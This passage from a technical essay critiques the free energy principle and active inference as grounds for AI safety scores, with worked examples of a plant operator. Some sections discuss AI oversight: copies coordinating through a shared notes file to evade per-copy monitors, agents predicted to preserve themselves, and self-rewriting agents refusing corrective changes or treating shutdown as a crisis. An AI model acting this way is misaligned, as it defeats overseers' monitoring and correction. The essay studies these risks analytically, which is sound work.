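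Newer versions of the theory attach the belief to the most likely internal state given the boundary, rather than the actual one. Biehl and colleagues call this a different proposal and do not claim to refute it. But anyone who knows the system's statistics can calculate the most likely internal state from the boundary alone. An observer could work out "the operator's belief" from the alarm and the lever without consulting the operator, so it is unclear in what sense the operator holds it.

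Biehl and colleagues point out that these objections do not affect agents that engineers have programmed to minimise free energy. The gatekeepers that Walters and colleagues attached to simulated cars compute their score whether or not the 2013 argument works, so the argument does not support the score.

### How few systems qualify

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often the conditions hold in the simplest systems that could meet them. They chose linear systems with random noise and only weak interactions between their parts. They think that if the principle doesn't apply well to these systems, it is unlikely to apply better to more complicated ones.

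The blanket condition holds approximately when the influences are very weak. As they grow stronger, indirect links appear between inside and outside, except in special layouts or where the links happen to cancel. The requirement on circulating motion is harder to meet because, in these systems, it forces the influences between groups to be symmetric. The alarm would have to affect the plant as strongly as the plant affects the alarm, whereas real alarms respond to the plant without affecting it. Aguilera and colleagues argue that living things also depend on asymmetric exchanges with their surroundings, for instance to regulate the flow of energy and matter.

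Aguilera and colleagues then asked how much one can learn from the principle about a system that does qualify. The free-energy result concerns the average flow, which is the average direction of motion over all the times the boundary is in a given state. They compared this with the actual movement of the most likely external state. In weakly coupled systems that meet the symmetry requirement, the average flow is zero to a first approximation while the most likely state keeps moving. The two agree only if there is no noise and the agent observes its environment without affecting it.

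In a reply to Biehl and colleagues, Friston, Da Costa and Parr accepted that the interpretation as inference "emerges only in expectation", that is, on average. Aguilera and colleagues quote this reply and respond, by analogy, that a population may maximise fitness on average, but this reveals little about what one animal will do next.

This matters more for safety than for biology. Suppose that 99 of every 100 cars approaching a junction slow down by 10 km/h, and that one speeds up by 50 km/h and crashes. The average car slows down by 9.4 km/h, which is correct but doesn't show that one car sped up and crashed.

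### From states to paths

In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) replies that the derivations by Aguilera and colleagues are largely correct but do not invalidate the principle. He accepts that the version of the principle based on steady states is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version based on paths, meaning whole histories of a system instead of its state at one moment, would restore the principle's explanatory power.

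Friston and colleagues published such a version in 2023. *From Physics to Sentience* (Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues, 2024) welcomes it as an advance because it describes changing systems as well as settled ones. The paper also objects that this version assumes the system's rule of motion stays the same over "some relevant time interval", without specifying how much change would matter or which intervals are relevant. It finds that such tacit assumptions make individual claims difficult or impossible to evaluate.

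Thinking in paths solves the problem with the operator's memory. Given a complete record of the alarm and the lever, the memory adds no information about the plant, provided that the operator began the job with no special knowledge of it. But this independence follows from the arrows alone and holds for almost anything whose inputs and outputs someone could record in full, so the blanket condition now excludes much less.

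### Boundaries in a model and boundaries in the world

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) raises the more basic question of whether a Markov blanket belongs to a system or only to somebody's model of it. Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for simplifying probabilistic models. In one textbook model, a cat or a burglar can set off a motion-sensitive alarm. Once you know that something moved, learning that it was the cat doesn't change the chance that the alarm rang. This is a fact about how the variables in the model are connected, not about a physical boundary in the house.

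Bruineberg and colleagues call such features of models "Pearl blankets" and supposed real boundaries, such as the edge of an organism, "Friston blankets". They argue that researchers often move from claims about one to claims about the other, and that the success of the mathematics cannot justify that step without further philosophical premises.

Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. The same spinal neurons can respond to a doctor's hammer or to a command from the patient's brain. A variable's Markov blanket includes the other causes of its effects, so the blanket around the patient's motor command includes the hammer. Adding the tendons and sensory nerves between the hammer and the neurons to the model would change the blanket.

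Friston's 2013 simulation of a primordial soup involved similar choices. He defined the eight most densely connected particles as the inside. He counted electrochemical influences between particles but ignored the simulation's mechanical forces. Bruineberg and colleagues note that a different threshold for a connection would have produced a very different map of connections.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that the distinction is helpful but argue that it is too sharp, and that interpretations lie on a continuum from modelling tool to real boundary. Someone still has to show where on that continuum a particular blanket belongs. A biologist can examine a cell membrane under a microscope without first adopting a statistical model of the cell, but a language model has no membrane to examine.

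### Where is the boundary of a language-model agent?

*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) describes today's AI agents as models that developers have extended with external tools, memory and planning. It also reports criticism that Markov blankets are poorly suited to open systems whose boundaries are porous or short-lived.

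The example here is an agent that answers a company's customer emails. It runs on a language model, keeps notes in a shared file and can search the web. The table applies the definition of a blanket to this agent by hand, as an analysis rather than a published derivation.

| Boundary drawn around | What is inside | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy | The model's weights and the current conversation | The notes are outside, although the agent's plans may depend on them |
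| The copy, its notes and its tools | The file and the search tool as well | Staff can edit the file directly, so the outside reaches the inside without crossing the boundary |
| All copies running at once | Every current conversation | Copies start and stop constantly, so the set of variables keeps changing |
| The model and its successors | The training process as well | Retraining changes the weights, so the long-run statistics may never settle |

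On Roman Leventov's reading of the principle in *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*, virtually anything we can think of is an agent, and so is its environment. He treats the many copies of a network running at the same time in different places as a single "batch agent". He also counts lineages of models, such as the series from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, as agents. If he is right, the principle permits every row of the table and gives an evaluator no reason to prefer one.

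The choice of boundary can determine whether a monitor detects a danger. Suppose one copy writes "delete the backups on Friday" in the shared file, and on Friday another copy reads the note and deletes them. A monitor that scores each copy separately registers one copy writing a note and another following an instruction, while a monitor that draws the boundary around both copies and the file can detect a plan.

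Retraining is a problem for the path-based version too. A model's weights may encode where the company's offices are because that was in the training data, before the model received any email. The weights are then informative about the outside world even given a complete record of the model's conversations. The record would have to include the training data to restore the independence.

The steady-state assumption is also doubtful. An agent that books a flight stops when it has the ticket, and its developer may replace the model next month. An evaluator could restrict the claim to the period when the weights are fixed. But fixed weights do not guarantee stable statistics, because customers change what they ask for and attackers change their methods.

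Engineers can build a more definite boundary around an AI system by running it in a sandbox, listing every channel through which information can enter or leave, and testing whether information can get in or out any other way. These steps give an evaluator good reason to trust a record of the system's inputs and outputs, and they don't depend on the free energy principle.

### Meeting the conditions does not make a system safe

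Suppose a system passes all these checks. In the linear systems that Aguilera and colleagues study, the blanket condition and the requirement on circulating motion depend on the noise and on how strongly the variables influence one another. Neither depends on the system's average state, which is a separate parameter.

If a heating controller meets every condition while keeping a hospital ward near 20°C, it still meets them after all of its target values are raised so that it keeps the ward near 45°C. The temperature fluctuates by the same amount as before, and 45°C is now as unsurprising for the system as 20°C was, but the patients are in mortal danger.

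The same conditions hold for a safe controller and a deadly one, so they cannot imply safety. Any argument that a free-energy agent is safe must add something to these conditions, and two proposals show what that might be.

### Surprise minimisation as natural caution

Wen expects active inference agents to be cautious and calls this a "natural" risk aversion. He contrasts them with reinforcement learning agents, which may exploit flaws in the reward their designers specified.

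A small active inference agent in charge of the plant illustrates this caution. Its preference distribution assigns probability 0.99 to an accident and 0.01 to a quiet day. If the agent already knows the plant's hidden state, no plan offers any information gain, so expected free energy is just the expected negative log probability of the outcome under its preferences.

| Plan | Probability of an accident | Expected free energy |
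|---|---|---|
| Disable the cooling system | 1 | 0.01 |
| Loosen a valve and hope | 0.5 | 2.31 |
| Run the plant properly | 0 | 4.61 |

The agent is averse to risk, but only in the sense that it avoids plans that might fail to cause harm. It disables the cooling system rather than choosing the plan with the loose valve, because that plan might not work.

Wen's argument therefore depends on accurate forecasts and well-chosen preferences, even for situations that nobody foresaw. He plans to supply some of this by hand, by putting "immutable safety constraints" in the agents' prompts and human values at the top of a hierarchy of agents. If those constraints work, they may well make the system safer, but developers could also put them in the prompts of other kinds of agent.

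Wen also claims that the hierarchy of agents guarantees safety. A Markov blanket surrounds each agent, and he writes that errors in a lower agent cannot spread beyond its blanket without approval from a higher level. But a Markov blanket does not stop anything from passing through it. The alarm acts as a blanket between the hazard and the plant operator, who has no other source of information about the hazard, yet a false alarm still reaches the operator. The approval rule, not the blanket, would contain errors in Wen's design. Engineers can build such a rule into any system of agents and then test whether errors get past it.

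Wen himself predicts that these agents will gather resources and try to preserve themselves, which is some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers. He wants future studies to look for survival strategies in agents that are about to be phased out, and he relies on readable preferences and auditable records to keep this behaviour in check.

### An agent afraid to change itself

An AI system that can rewrite itself might use each improvement to make the next one faster. Buteau argues in *The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (2026) that an active inference agent would hold back from this, because it would judge rewrites by their expected free energy, as it does any other plan, and large rewrites would score badly.

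Buteau identifies two costs. If the agent changes how it perceives, it cannot cheaply predict what it would observe afterwards. If it changes its preferences or other parts of its model, its successor may act in ways that lead to outcomes the present agent doesn't want. For small changes, each cost has a lower bound that grows with the square of the size of the change. The derivation rests on four assumptions:

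- The agent evaluates rewrites, and its own efforts to predict their effects, by expected free energy.
- It cannot afford to simulate its successor exactly.
- A different model leads to correspondingly different behaviour.
- The changed parts of the model have consequences that the agent would observe.

The penalty for changing preferences also requires that the agent not be "desperate", meaning it must expect to get roughly what it prefers. The result helps only if the preferences are good at the start. Buteau says the results are "conditioned on initial alignment and do not solve it".

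The agent that prefers accidents shows how much depends on that condition. It is not desperate, since it expects to disable the cooling system and get its accident. It would still refuse a rewrite that made its successor prefer quiet days. Under its present preferences, the expected free energy is 0.01 nats if it keeps its current model and 4.61 nats if it accepts the rewrite, so it refuses by a margin of 4.6 nats. A well-designed agent with the opposite preferences would refuse a corrupting rewrite by the same margin.

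Buteau acknowledges this symmetry and concludes that people would have to correct a misaligned agent from outside. The brake therefore protects whatever preferences the agent has when it becomes able to rewrite itself, including any the designers got wrong. An agent that maximised expected utility would refuse the same rewrites for the same reason. Buteau cites earlier work on how such agents preserve their goals, and argues that an active inference agent would also protect its perception and beliefs.

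The extra protection for perception depends on how uncertainty is calculated. Suppose the agent considers installing a noiseless sensor that has a one-half probability of being wired backwards. Even if the agent knew the state of the plant, it could not predict the reading, and Buteau's calculation adds a penalty of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for this uncertainty. But Buteau also defines the agent's own model as part of the hidden state, which makes the wiring another hidden variable. Given the state of the plant and the wiring, the reading is certain, so the ambiguity term in the standard formula is zero. The penalty appears only if the agent averages over the possible wirings before calculating the ambiguity, and expected free energy does not require this averaging.

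The brake also weakens in an emergency. In Buteau's simulations, the advantage an agent could foresee from a rewrite was 100 to 400 times larger when, according to its own model, it could not reach its preferred outcomes. Buteau considers this desirable in a well-aligned agent, because people would share the crisis and want a bold response. But an agent that prefers to stay in operation might treat its own shutdown as a crisis even though people would not.

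The simulations, on models with 28 to 1,738 parameters, confirmed that the penalty Buteau calculates for changing perception grows with roughly the square of the change. They did not test whether an agent would refuse a high-penalty rewrite when it had the choice. Buteau also states that current deep learning lacks the properties the argument needs, so the argument does not apply to today's language models.

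Buteau proposes testing the missing step by letting an active inference agent choose among ready-made successors that differ from it by varying amounts. If the agent chose very different successors as readily as similar ones, the claim that cost deters it would be false. Researchers could run the same experiment on an agent that starts with harmful preferences and include a corrected version of it among the successors.

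## Rewriting a free-energy score in the terms of known methods

An evaluator can learn a lot about a free-energy score before running any experiment by replacing each part of its formula with the older name for the same quantity. Statisticians, economists and control engineers have used most of these quantities for decades, know how to compute them and where they fail, and have rival methods to compare them with.

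### Two ways to split expected free energy

Papers on active inference often define the expected free energy of a plan π as

G(π) = E[ ln q(x | π) − ln p̃(o, x) ]

The average is over the hidden states x and observations o that the agent forecasts for the plan, and q(x | π) is its forecast of the state alone. The distribution p̃(o, x) combines forecasts with preferences. It is the preference distribution p̃(o) multiplied by q(x | o, π), the belief the agent would hold after observing o. Substituting this product gives

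G(π) = E[ −ln p̃(o) ] − E[ ln q(x | o, π) − ln q(x | π) ]

The first average is the expected cost and the second is the information gain, so this is the formula from the first section.

Statisticians know the information gain as the mutual information between state and observation. They can also calculate it from entropies. The entropy H of a distribution is its average surprise, which is zero for a certain outcome and 0.693 nats for a fair coin. The identity is

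information gain = H[ q(o | π) ] − E[ H[ p(o | x) ] ]

In words, it is how unpredictable the observation is now, minus how unpredictable it would still be if the agent knew the state. Putting this into G and grouping the expected cost with the first entropy gives the other common formula:

G(π) = KL( q(o | π) || p̃(o) ) + E[ H[ p(o | x) ] ]

Active inference papers call the KL divergence "risk" and the remaining entropy "ambiguity".

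Suppose a sensor in the plant displays "clear" or "hazard" and is right 80% of the time in both states. The designers assign a preference probability of 0.99 to "clear". The plan to repair a valve first leaves a 10% chance of a hazard, and the plan to carry on leaves a 50% chance.

| Plan | Expected cost | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair first | 1.205 | 0.073 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 1.132 |
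| Carry on | 2.308 | 0.193 | 1.614 | 0.500 | 2.115 |

In each row, cost minus information gain equals risk plus ambiguity, apart from rounding. Both plans have the same ambiguity because the sensor is equally unreliable in both states, but they differ in information gain. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains that risk and ambiguity each contain one of the two entropies that make up the information gain. The ambiguity alone therefore doesn't show how much information gain contributes to a plan's score.

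A single value of G can also hide a trade-off. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) points out that expected cost and mutual information depend on the same forecast, so improving one may worsen the other. A plan with a high expected cost that teaches the agent a lot can have the same G as a plan with a low expected cost that teaches it nothing. An evaluator should therefore ask for expected cost and mutual information separately.

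### The cost term is expected loss

Suppose the designers start with a loss L(o) for each outcome and set

p̃(o) = exp( −β L(o) ) / Z

This is the Boltzmann distribution from statistical physics. Z is the sum of exp(−βL) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is the inverse temperature. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

E[ −ln p̃(o) ] = β E[ L(o) ] + ln Z

Since β and ln Z are the same for every plan, the expected cost ranks plans exactly as expected loss does.

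The plant operator's decision from the first section shows this. With β set to 0.1, the three losses become these preferences:

| Outcome | Loss | Preference probability | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant runs safely | 0 | 0.728 | 0.318 |
| Operator stops the plant | 10 | 0.268 | 1.318 |
| Accident | 50 | 0.005 | 5.318 |

After the alarm, when the probability of a hazard is one third, stopping has a free-energy score of 1.318 nats, lower than the 1.985 for running. The difference is 0.1 times the difference in expected loss, so stopping also has the lower expected loss, and the operator should still stop.

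Thresholds are harder to carry over, because the expected loss that corresponds to a given score depends on β. With β at 0.1, a score of 2 nats corresponds to an expected loss of 16.8 units. If the designers raise β to 0.2, the same score corresponds to 9.4 units. An operator who intervenes at 2 nats would then do so at a much lower expected loss, although the ranking of plans by expected loss has not changed.

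The conversion also works in reverse, so designers who write down preference probabilities have chosen a loss function, whether or not they intended to. The logarithm makes it easy to choose a poor one. Lowering the preference probability of an accident from 1% to 0.01% only doubles its loss, from 4.6 to 9.2 nats. Multiplying the original loss by a thousand would require a preference probability of about 10^−2000, which is too small for a computer's standard number format, so it is much easier to write down the loss directly.

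Some applied papers already use the older name. *EcoNet* (2025), which plans household energy use with active inference, labels the preference term "expected utility". The other parts translate as follows:

| Name in free-energy papers | Older name |
|---|---|
| Negative log of the preference distribution | Loss, multiplied by β and shifted by a constant |
| Extrinsic or pragmatic value | Expected utility |
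| Intrinsic or epistemic value | Mutual information |
| Risk | The objective of KL control |
| Ambiguity | Conditional entropy |

### Two quantities called free energy

*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) distinguishes two ideas that share a name and a similar formula.

One comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution that assumes the least beyond what one knows. Applied to decisions, it adds a penalty for deliberation to the expected loss. A decision-maker with limited time does not always find the best action. If all actions start out equally likely, it chooses each one with a probability proportional to exp(−β × expected loss). After the alarm, an operator would stop the plant 66% of the time with β at 0.1 and 99.9% of the time with β at 1.

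The other formula is variational free energy, which compares a trial belief with a reference function, such as the generative model in Bayesian inference. This calculation requires no limit on deliberation or trade-off with loss. Gottwald and Braun show that each formula can be converted into the other, but stress that the two have different justifications. Evidence that people deliberate imperfectly therefore does not support variational free energy as a measure of danger.

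Expected free energy does not follow automatically from variational free energy. According to Gottwald and Braun, in the most popular version of active inference, researchers design expected free energy by hand as a value for each action and insert it into the reference function. The reference function then changes with the beliefs, so perception and action together are not a single variational inference.

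Later work has partly answered this objection. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, recast the planning problem as ordinary variational inference. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, explain that this works by adding "epistemic priors" to the generative model. That makes the mathematics more unified, but the choice to add those priors still needs its own justification.

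### Control as inference

Reinforcement learning researchers have their own method for turning decisions into inference, called control as inference. They add a yes-or-no variable for success to the model, make success more probable for better outcomes, and then infer which action the agent probably took, given that it succeeded.

Gottwald and Braun show that the version of active inference that Schwöbel and colleagues published in 2018 is a special case of control as inference. This version multiplies the preference distribution directly into the generative model, so an outcome's preference probability plays the same role as its probability of success. An evaluator can therefore use the existing literature on control as inference for a score of this type.

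That literature includes a warning that inferring an action from success can favor the action with the higher expected loss. In the plant example, let the probability of success be exp(−0.1 × loss), which is 1 for running safely, 0.368 for stopping and 0.007 for an accident. After the alarm, the probability of success is 0.368 if the operator stops the plant and 0.669 if the operator keeps it running. If both actions were equally likely beforehand, a successful operator probably kept the plant running, even though running has the higher expected loss.

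The method averages exp(−β × loss) instead of the loss itself. An accident with a loss of 50 adds almost nothing to this average, and one with a loss of 5,000 adds hardly less, so the severity of an accident barely affects the result. In mathematical finance, the logarithm of such an average gives the entropic risk measure. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) describes how this measure can be either risk-seeking or risk-averse. The calculation for the plant uses the risk-seeking form.

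*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual remedy, which is to keep the agent's forecast of the world fixed while it infers its action, so that it cannot assume good luck as well as a good choice. Each action's score is then its average log probability of success, which is −1 for stopping and −1.67 for running, so the operator stops. An evaluator should therefore check whether a score takes the logarithm before or after averaging.

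Millidge and colleagues also note that control as inference keeps an unbiased model of the world and adds the success variable to it, while active inference builds the goals into the model itself. This makes active inference harder to audit, because an entry of 0.01 for an accident might be a forecast or a preference. Expected free energy also includes an information gain term that control as inference lacks, so it favours exploratory actions that would teach the agent something, whereas control as inference only encourages random variety.

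In *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020) play down the difference. They argue that the success variable is just a general way to turn a cost into a probability, and that active inference is control as inference with partial observation and a cost defined on observations. In their main example, the controller treats a desired position as a measurement it has already received, and a heavy penalty for missing the position corresponds to a very precise measurement. Their simulated system estimated its state for 50 steps and then switched to controlling it, and the controls matched the standard solution from control engineering.

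The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Imohiosen and colleagues use a variational free energy in which desired observations replace future data. Millidge and colleagues compare control as inference with expected free energy, which also rewards gaining information. The reduction by Imohiosen and colleagues therefore does not cover information gain. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, traces the information-gain term to the choice of objective, since a closely related formula gives it the opposite sign.

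### Matching preferences instead of pursuing them

In KL control, a controller brings the distribution of a system's states as close as possible to a desired distribution. Millidge and colleagues show that active inference reduces to KL control when the agent can observe the state directly, because the ambiguity term is then zero and G equals the risk.

"Risk" here measures how far a plan's predicted outcomes diverge from the preference distribution, not the expected harm. Suppose the hidden state is whether an accident happens, a perfect sensor reports it, and the preference distribution again gives 0.99 to a quiet day and 0.01 to an accident. A plan with no chance of an accident has a risk of 0.01 nats. A plan with a 1% chance of an accident matches the preference distribution exactly, so its risk is zero and the agent chooses it over the accident-free plan.

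Splitting G the other way gives the same result. The more dangerous plan has an expected loss 0.046 nats higher, but it yields 0.056 nats of information because the agent will learn whether an accident happened. Expected loss alone would favour the plan with no accidents.

The result depends on how the modeller classifies the accident. If the agent already knows the hidden state and the accident is leftover randomness in its observations, the agent has nothing to learn, so G equals the expected cost and the agent prefers the plan without accidents. The plant and the preferences are the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs to know which variables the modeller counted as hidden states.

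Gottwald and Braun use a simple example with two actions to compare the methods in general. Under expected utility and control as inference, an agent chooses actions that are likely to lead to highly preferred outcomes. Under the popular version of active inference, the agent tries to match the whole preference distribution, as long as the ambiguity is low. Gottwald and Braun question whether a desired distribution is a good way to formulate preferences. Their doubt seems justified for safety, since designers who give an accident a probability of 0.01 in that distribution presumably do not want one accident in every hundred runs.

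### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, prove when minimising expected free energy also maximises expected reward. They set the preference distribution proportional to exp(β × reward), which is the Boltzmann formula above with reward in place of negative loss. They also assume that the agent knows the reward function and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The proofs require three further conditions.

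The first condition is zero temperature, which means letting β grow without limit. Raising β gives reward more weight but leaves the entropy terms unchanged, so in the limit reward decides every choice except ties. In the KL control example, assigning a preferred probability of 1% to an accident with a loss of 50 corresponds to a β of about 0.09. Doubling β lowers the accident rate the agent aims for to about 0.01%, and the rate approaches zero only as β approaches infinity. A designer who ranks plans by expected loss alone doesn't need this limit, because that ranking is correct at any positive β.

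Inference must also be exact. If the agent uses approximate beliefs, the result holds only as far as the approximation is good.

The standard version of active inference is guaranteed to maximise reward only when the agent plans one step ahead. A policy in active inference is usually a fixed sequence of actions, whereas in reinforcement learning it is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) notes that a score for fixed sequences does not represent how later actions would depend on what the agent observes.

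Suppose the plant's alarm is off, and switching it on adds 1 unit to the loss. Running without it has an expected loss of 5. The fixed sequence "switch on the alarm, then run" has an expected loss of 6, and "switch on the alarm, then stop" has 11. An agent that compares fixed sequences by expected loss will therefore leave the alarm off. But the operator can do better by choosing whether to stop after checking the alarm, which no fixed sequence allows. Switching it on, then stopping if it sounds and running if it is silent, has an expected loss of 1 + 0.27 × 10 + 0.01 × 50 = 4.2 units.

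A recursive version called sophisticated inference solves this problem. It works out the best final action for every situation that might arise, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present. Da Costa and colleagues show that in the zero-temperature limit this is the same as backward induction, which Ernst Zermelo developed in 1913 to study chess. They also note that the published version uses approximate inference to save computing time, so it may not reach the optimum in practice.

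These theorems show when active inference agrees with an older standard, but not that it does better. Da Costa and colleagues cite studies in which active inference agents matched or outperformed reinforcement learning agents, but such results depend on the algorithms and tasks used.

### Four formulas with one name

Papers differ in what they compute under the name "expected free energy". *Reframing the expected free energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) examines four formulas and tries to derive them all from one definition.

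| Formula | Where it expresses preferences |
|---|---|
| Risk over observations plus ambiguity | Observations |
| Expected cost minus information gain | Observations |
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | Hidden states |
| Expected energy minus entropy of states | Hidden states and observations together |

The first two formulas are equal, as shown above. The last two are also equal to each other if a state produces observations with the same probabilities in the preference distribution as in the forecast. Under that assumption, the last two are at least as large as the first two, and usually larger.

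Champion and colleagues find that neither starting point is satisfactory. Risk over states plus ambiguity has a published justification, which assumes that the agent will reach its preferred distribution of states, but it yields only the two formulas in the bottom half of the table. Risk over observations plus ambiguity yields all four, two of them only as upper bounds, but has no rigorous justification so far. Wen and Walters and colleagues use expected cost minus information gain, which belongs with this second definition.

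Friston and colleagues have derived conditions under which all four agree, but those conditions require almost no randomness in what the agent senses. Many systems that need a risk score have noisy sensors.

Choosing a different formula can change the ranking of plans. For example, designers using the same 80% sensor might set the preferred probability of a safe state at 0.99, then compare a plan that never causes a hazard with one that causes a hazard 2.5% of the time.

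| Plan | Risk over observations plus ambiguity | Risk over states plus ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| No hazard | 0.5005 | 0.5105 |
| Hazard 2.5% of the time | 0.5006 | 0.5084 |

The safe plan scores narrowly better under the formula based on observations, while the plan with hazards scores better under the one based on states. Champion and colleagues leave open whether minimising the two formulas leads to different behaviour. This example also shows that minimising the upper bound need not minimise the quantity below it, although they remark that it will.

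Both definitions are still in use. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) uses risk over states, and *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) uses risk over observations. If a safety document reports "the expected free energy" without a formula, readers can't tell which quantity was measured.

### Preferences that a sensor cannot express

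Champion and colleagues also find that a preference about observations may not correspond to any preference about states. If s is the preferred probability that the plant is clear, the 80% sensor fixes the preferred probability of the display showing "clear":

p̃("clear") = 0.8 s + 0.2 (1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6 s

Since s must be between 0 and 1, the result must be between 0.2 and 0.8. A 99% preference for "clear" would require s to be about 1.32 and the preferred probability of a hazard to be −0.32, which is impossible. Champion and colleagues give a similar example in which the sensor is right 60% of the time and the designers want an 80% preference, which would require probabilities of 2 and −1.

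Even if the plant were always safe, this sensor would show "clear" only 80% of the time. A display that showed "clear" 99% of the time would have to be faulty or tampered with. So an agent that prefers a "clear" display does not necessarily prefer a safe plant.

The first table in this section used this 99% preference, and its arithmetic was valid. Champion and colleagues emphasise that an agent can work coherently with preferences about observations alone or states alone. The limit applies when designers need both in one framework or want to move between the four formulas. A sensor that identifies the state perfectly removes the limit, and an uninformative one allows only a 50% preference.

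Preferences about states are always valid, so in principle they are the safer choice. But in an agent built on neural networks, the hidden states may be learned quantities that nobody can interpret, so designers may have no practical way to say which states they prefer. The designers may then have to state preferences about observations and check each one against the sensor model.

### What a reduction shows

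If a free-energy score reduces to β times expected loss plus a constant, it ranks plans the same way as an ordinary expected-loss score with the same inputs. Evidence that it predicts crashes is then evidence for the simulator and the chosen losses. If the score also includes an information-gain term, its ranking can differ, and only comparing the score with and without that term can show whether the difference is an improvement.

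A score that reduces to expected loss can still predict very well when the simulator is good, and the free-energy notation can still be useful. Gottwald and Braun point out that simple versions of several inference algorithms existed before anyone wrote them in terms of free energy, and that the new form usually led to extensions and refinements. Imohiosen and colleagues also see a practical benefit in treating control as inference, because it lets engineers use mature approximation methods on nonlinear problems. A developer can claim these advantages by showing that the free-energy version runs faster, handles a harder problem or is easier to maintain.

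## Testing whether rewarding information improves decisions

Expected free energy can be written as expected loss minus information gain, so only the information gain can distinguish it from an ordinary expected-loss score. Bayesian decision theory also accounts for information, through the value of information, which is how much an observation would improve later decisions. An observation can change beliefs a lot without improving any decision, so an agent that seeks information gain will sometimes act differently from one that seeks valuable information.

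### Whether to probe the pumps

Suppose one of a plant's two pumps has a hidden fault, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. The operator must replace one pump tomorrow. Running the plant as usual today has a loss of 1.0. Probing the pumps raises today's loss to 1.5 but reveals which one is faulty.

With β set to 1, these losses correspond to preference probabilities of 0.223 for each of the two probe readings and 0.368 for an ordinary day without a reading. The remaining 0.186 is the probability of observations that neither plan produces. The probe would move the operator from a fifty-fifty belief to certainty, an information gain of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The expected free energy is therefore 1.5 − 0.693 = 0.807 for probing and 1.0 for not probing, so an agent that minimises it will probe.

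This calculation leaves out the cost of replacing the wrong pump. An operator who probes will replace the right one, and an operator who guesses will be wrong half the time. The total expected losses over both days are:

| Plan | Wrong pump costs 2 | Wrong pump costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, then replace the faulty pump | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Don't probe, then guess | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The information is worth half the loss from a mistake, and the probe adds 0.5 to today's loss. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore to probe when the loss from a mistake is 2, because the information is worth 1.0, and not to probe when that loss is 0.4, because the information is worth only 0.2. The information gain is 0.693 nats in both cases.

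Including tomorrow in the expected free energy does not help an agent that compares fixed sequences of actions. "Probe, then replace the left pump" and "don't probe, then replace the left pump" are each wrong half the time, so tomorrow adds the same amount to both scores. The agent still probes, regardless of how much a mistake costs.

The agent can also skip a probe that is worth using. If the probe is right only 80% of the time, the information gain falls to 0.193 nats and the expected free energy of probing rises to 1.307, so the agent stops probing. But when a mistake carries a loss of 2, the probe still lowers the expected loss due to mistakes from 1.0 to 0.4. This reduction of 0.6 exceeds the 0.5 loss from probing, so a Bayes-optimal operator would use the probe.

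### Extending free energy to the future does not fix the sign

The information term does not follow from the free energy principle, so its supporters cannot claim that nobody chose it. Variational free energy scores a belief about an observation that has already arrived. To score a plan, a modeller has to average over forecast observations and then make two more choices.

One choice is whether to score the agent's belief before the observation, q(x | π), or after it, q(x | o, π). The other is how to turn a preference distribution over observations into one over observations and hidden states together. The modeller can multiply p̃(o) by either of the same two beliefs. The score is then the average of ln(scored belief) − ln p̃(o, x), and the probe gets these values:

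| Scored belief | p̃(o) multiplied by the belief before the observation | p̃(o) multiplied by the belief after the observation |
|---|---|---|
| After the observation | Cost plus information gain: 2.193 | Cost alone: 1.5 |
| Before the observation | Cost alone: 1.5 | Cost minus information gain: 0.807 |

The bottom right entry is expected free energy, and the top left is the "free energy of the future". Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley argue in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021) that the free energy of the future is the more natural extension of variational free energy. Variational free energy penalises a belief for moving away from the prior, and the free energy of the future applies the same penalty to belief changes the agent expects. An agent that minimises it therefore avoids learning. Probing scores 2.193 and not probing scores 1.0, so the agent never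 probes, even if a mistake would mean a loss of 2,000. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley conclude that exploration does not follow directly from minimising free energy into the future.

Supporters have also derived expected free energy from the physics behind the free energy principle. In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, Wei (2024) notes that this derivation assumes a "precise agent", whose future actions and observations have matching entropy. Whether real environments satisfy that assumption is an open question.

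The "epistemic priors" that turn planning into ordinary variational inference also do not determine whether information should be rewarded or penalised. In the revised version of their paper, de Vries and colleagues explain that they constructed these priors to make expected free energy appear in the result. One of the priors favours observations that would change the agent's beliefs about unknown features of its world. A modeller could put a minus sign in its exponent and get another valid inference problem, in which the agent avoids such observations.

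Neither sign is right for every decision, because the Bayes-optimal choice with a reliable probe depends on how bad a mistake would be, and neither score includes that.

### What the information term makes up for

Wei's better argument for the information term is that it partly corrects a flaw in how some agents plan. Wei studies partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which an agent acts step by step without directly seeing the state. The value of information in these problems goes back to Ronald Howard, who defined it in 1966 as the reward a decision-maker would give up to resolve an uncertainty.

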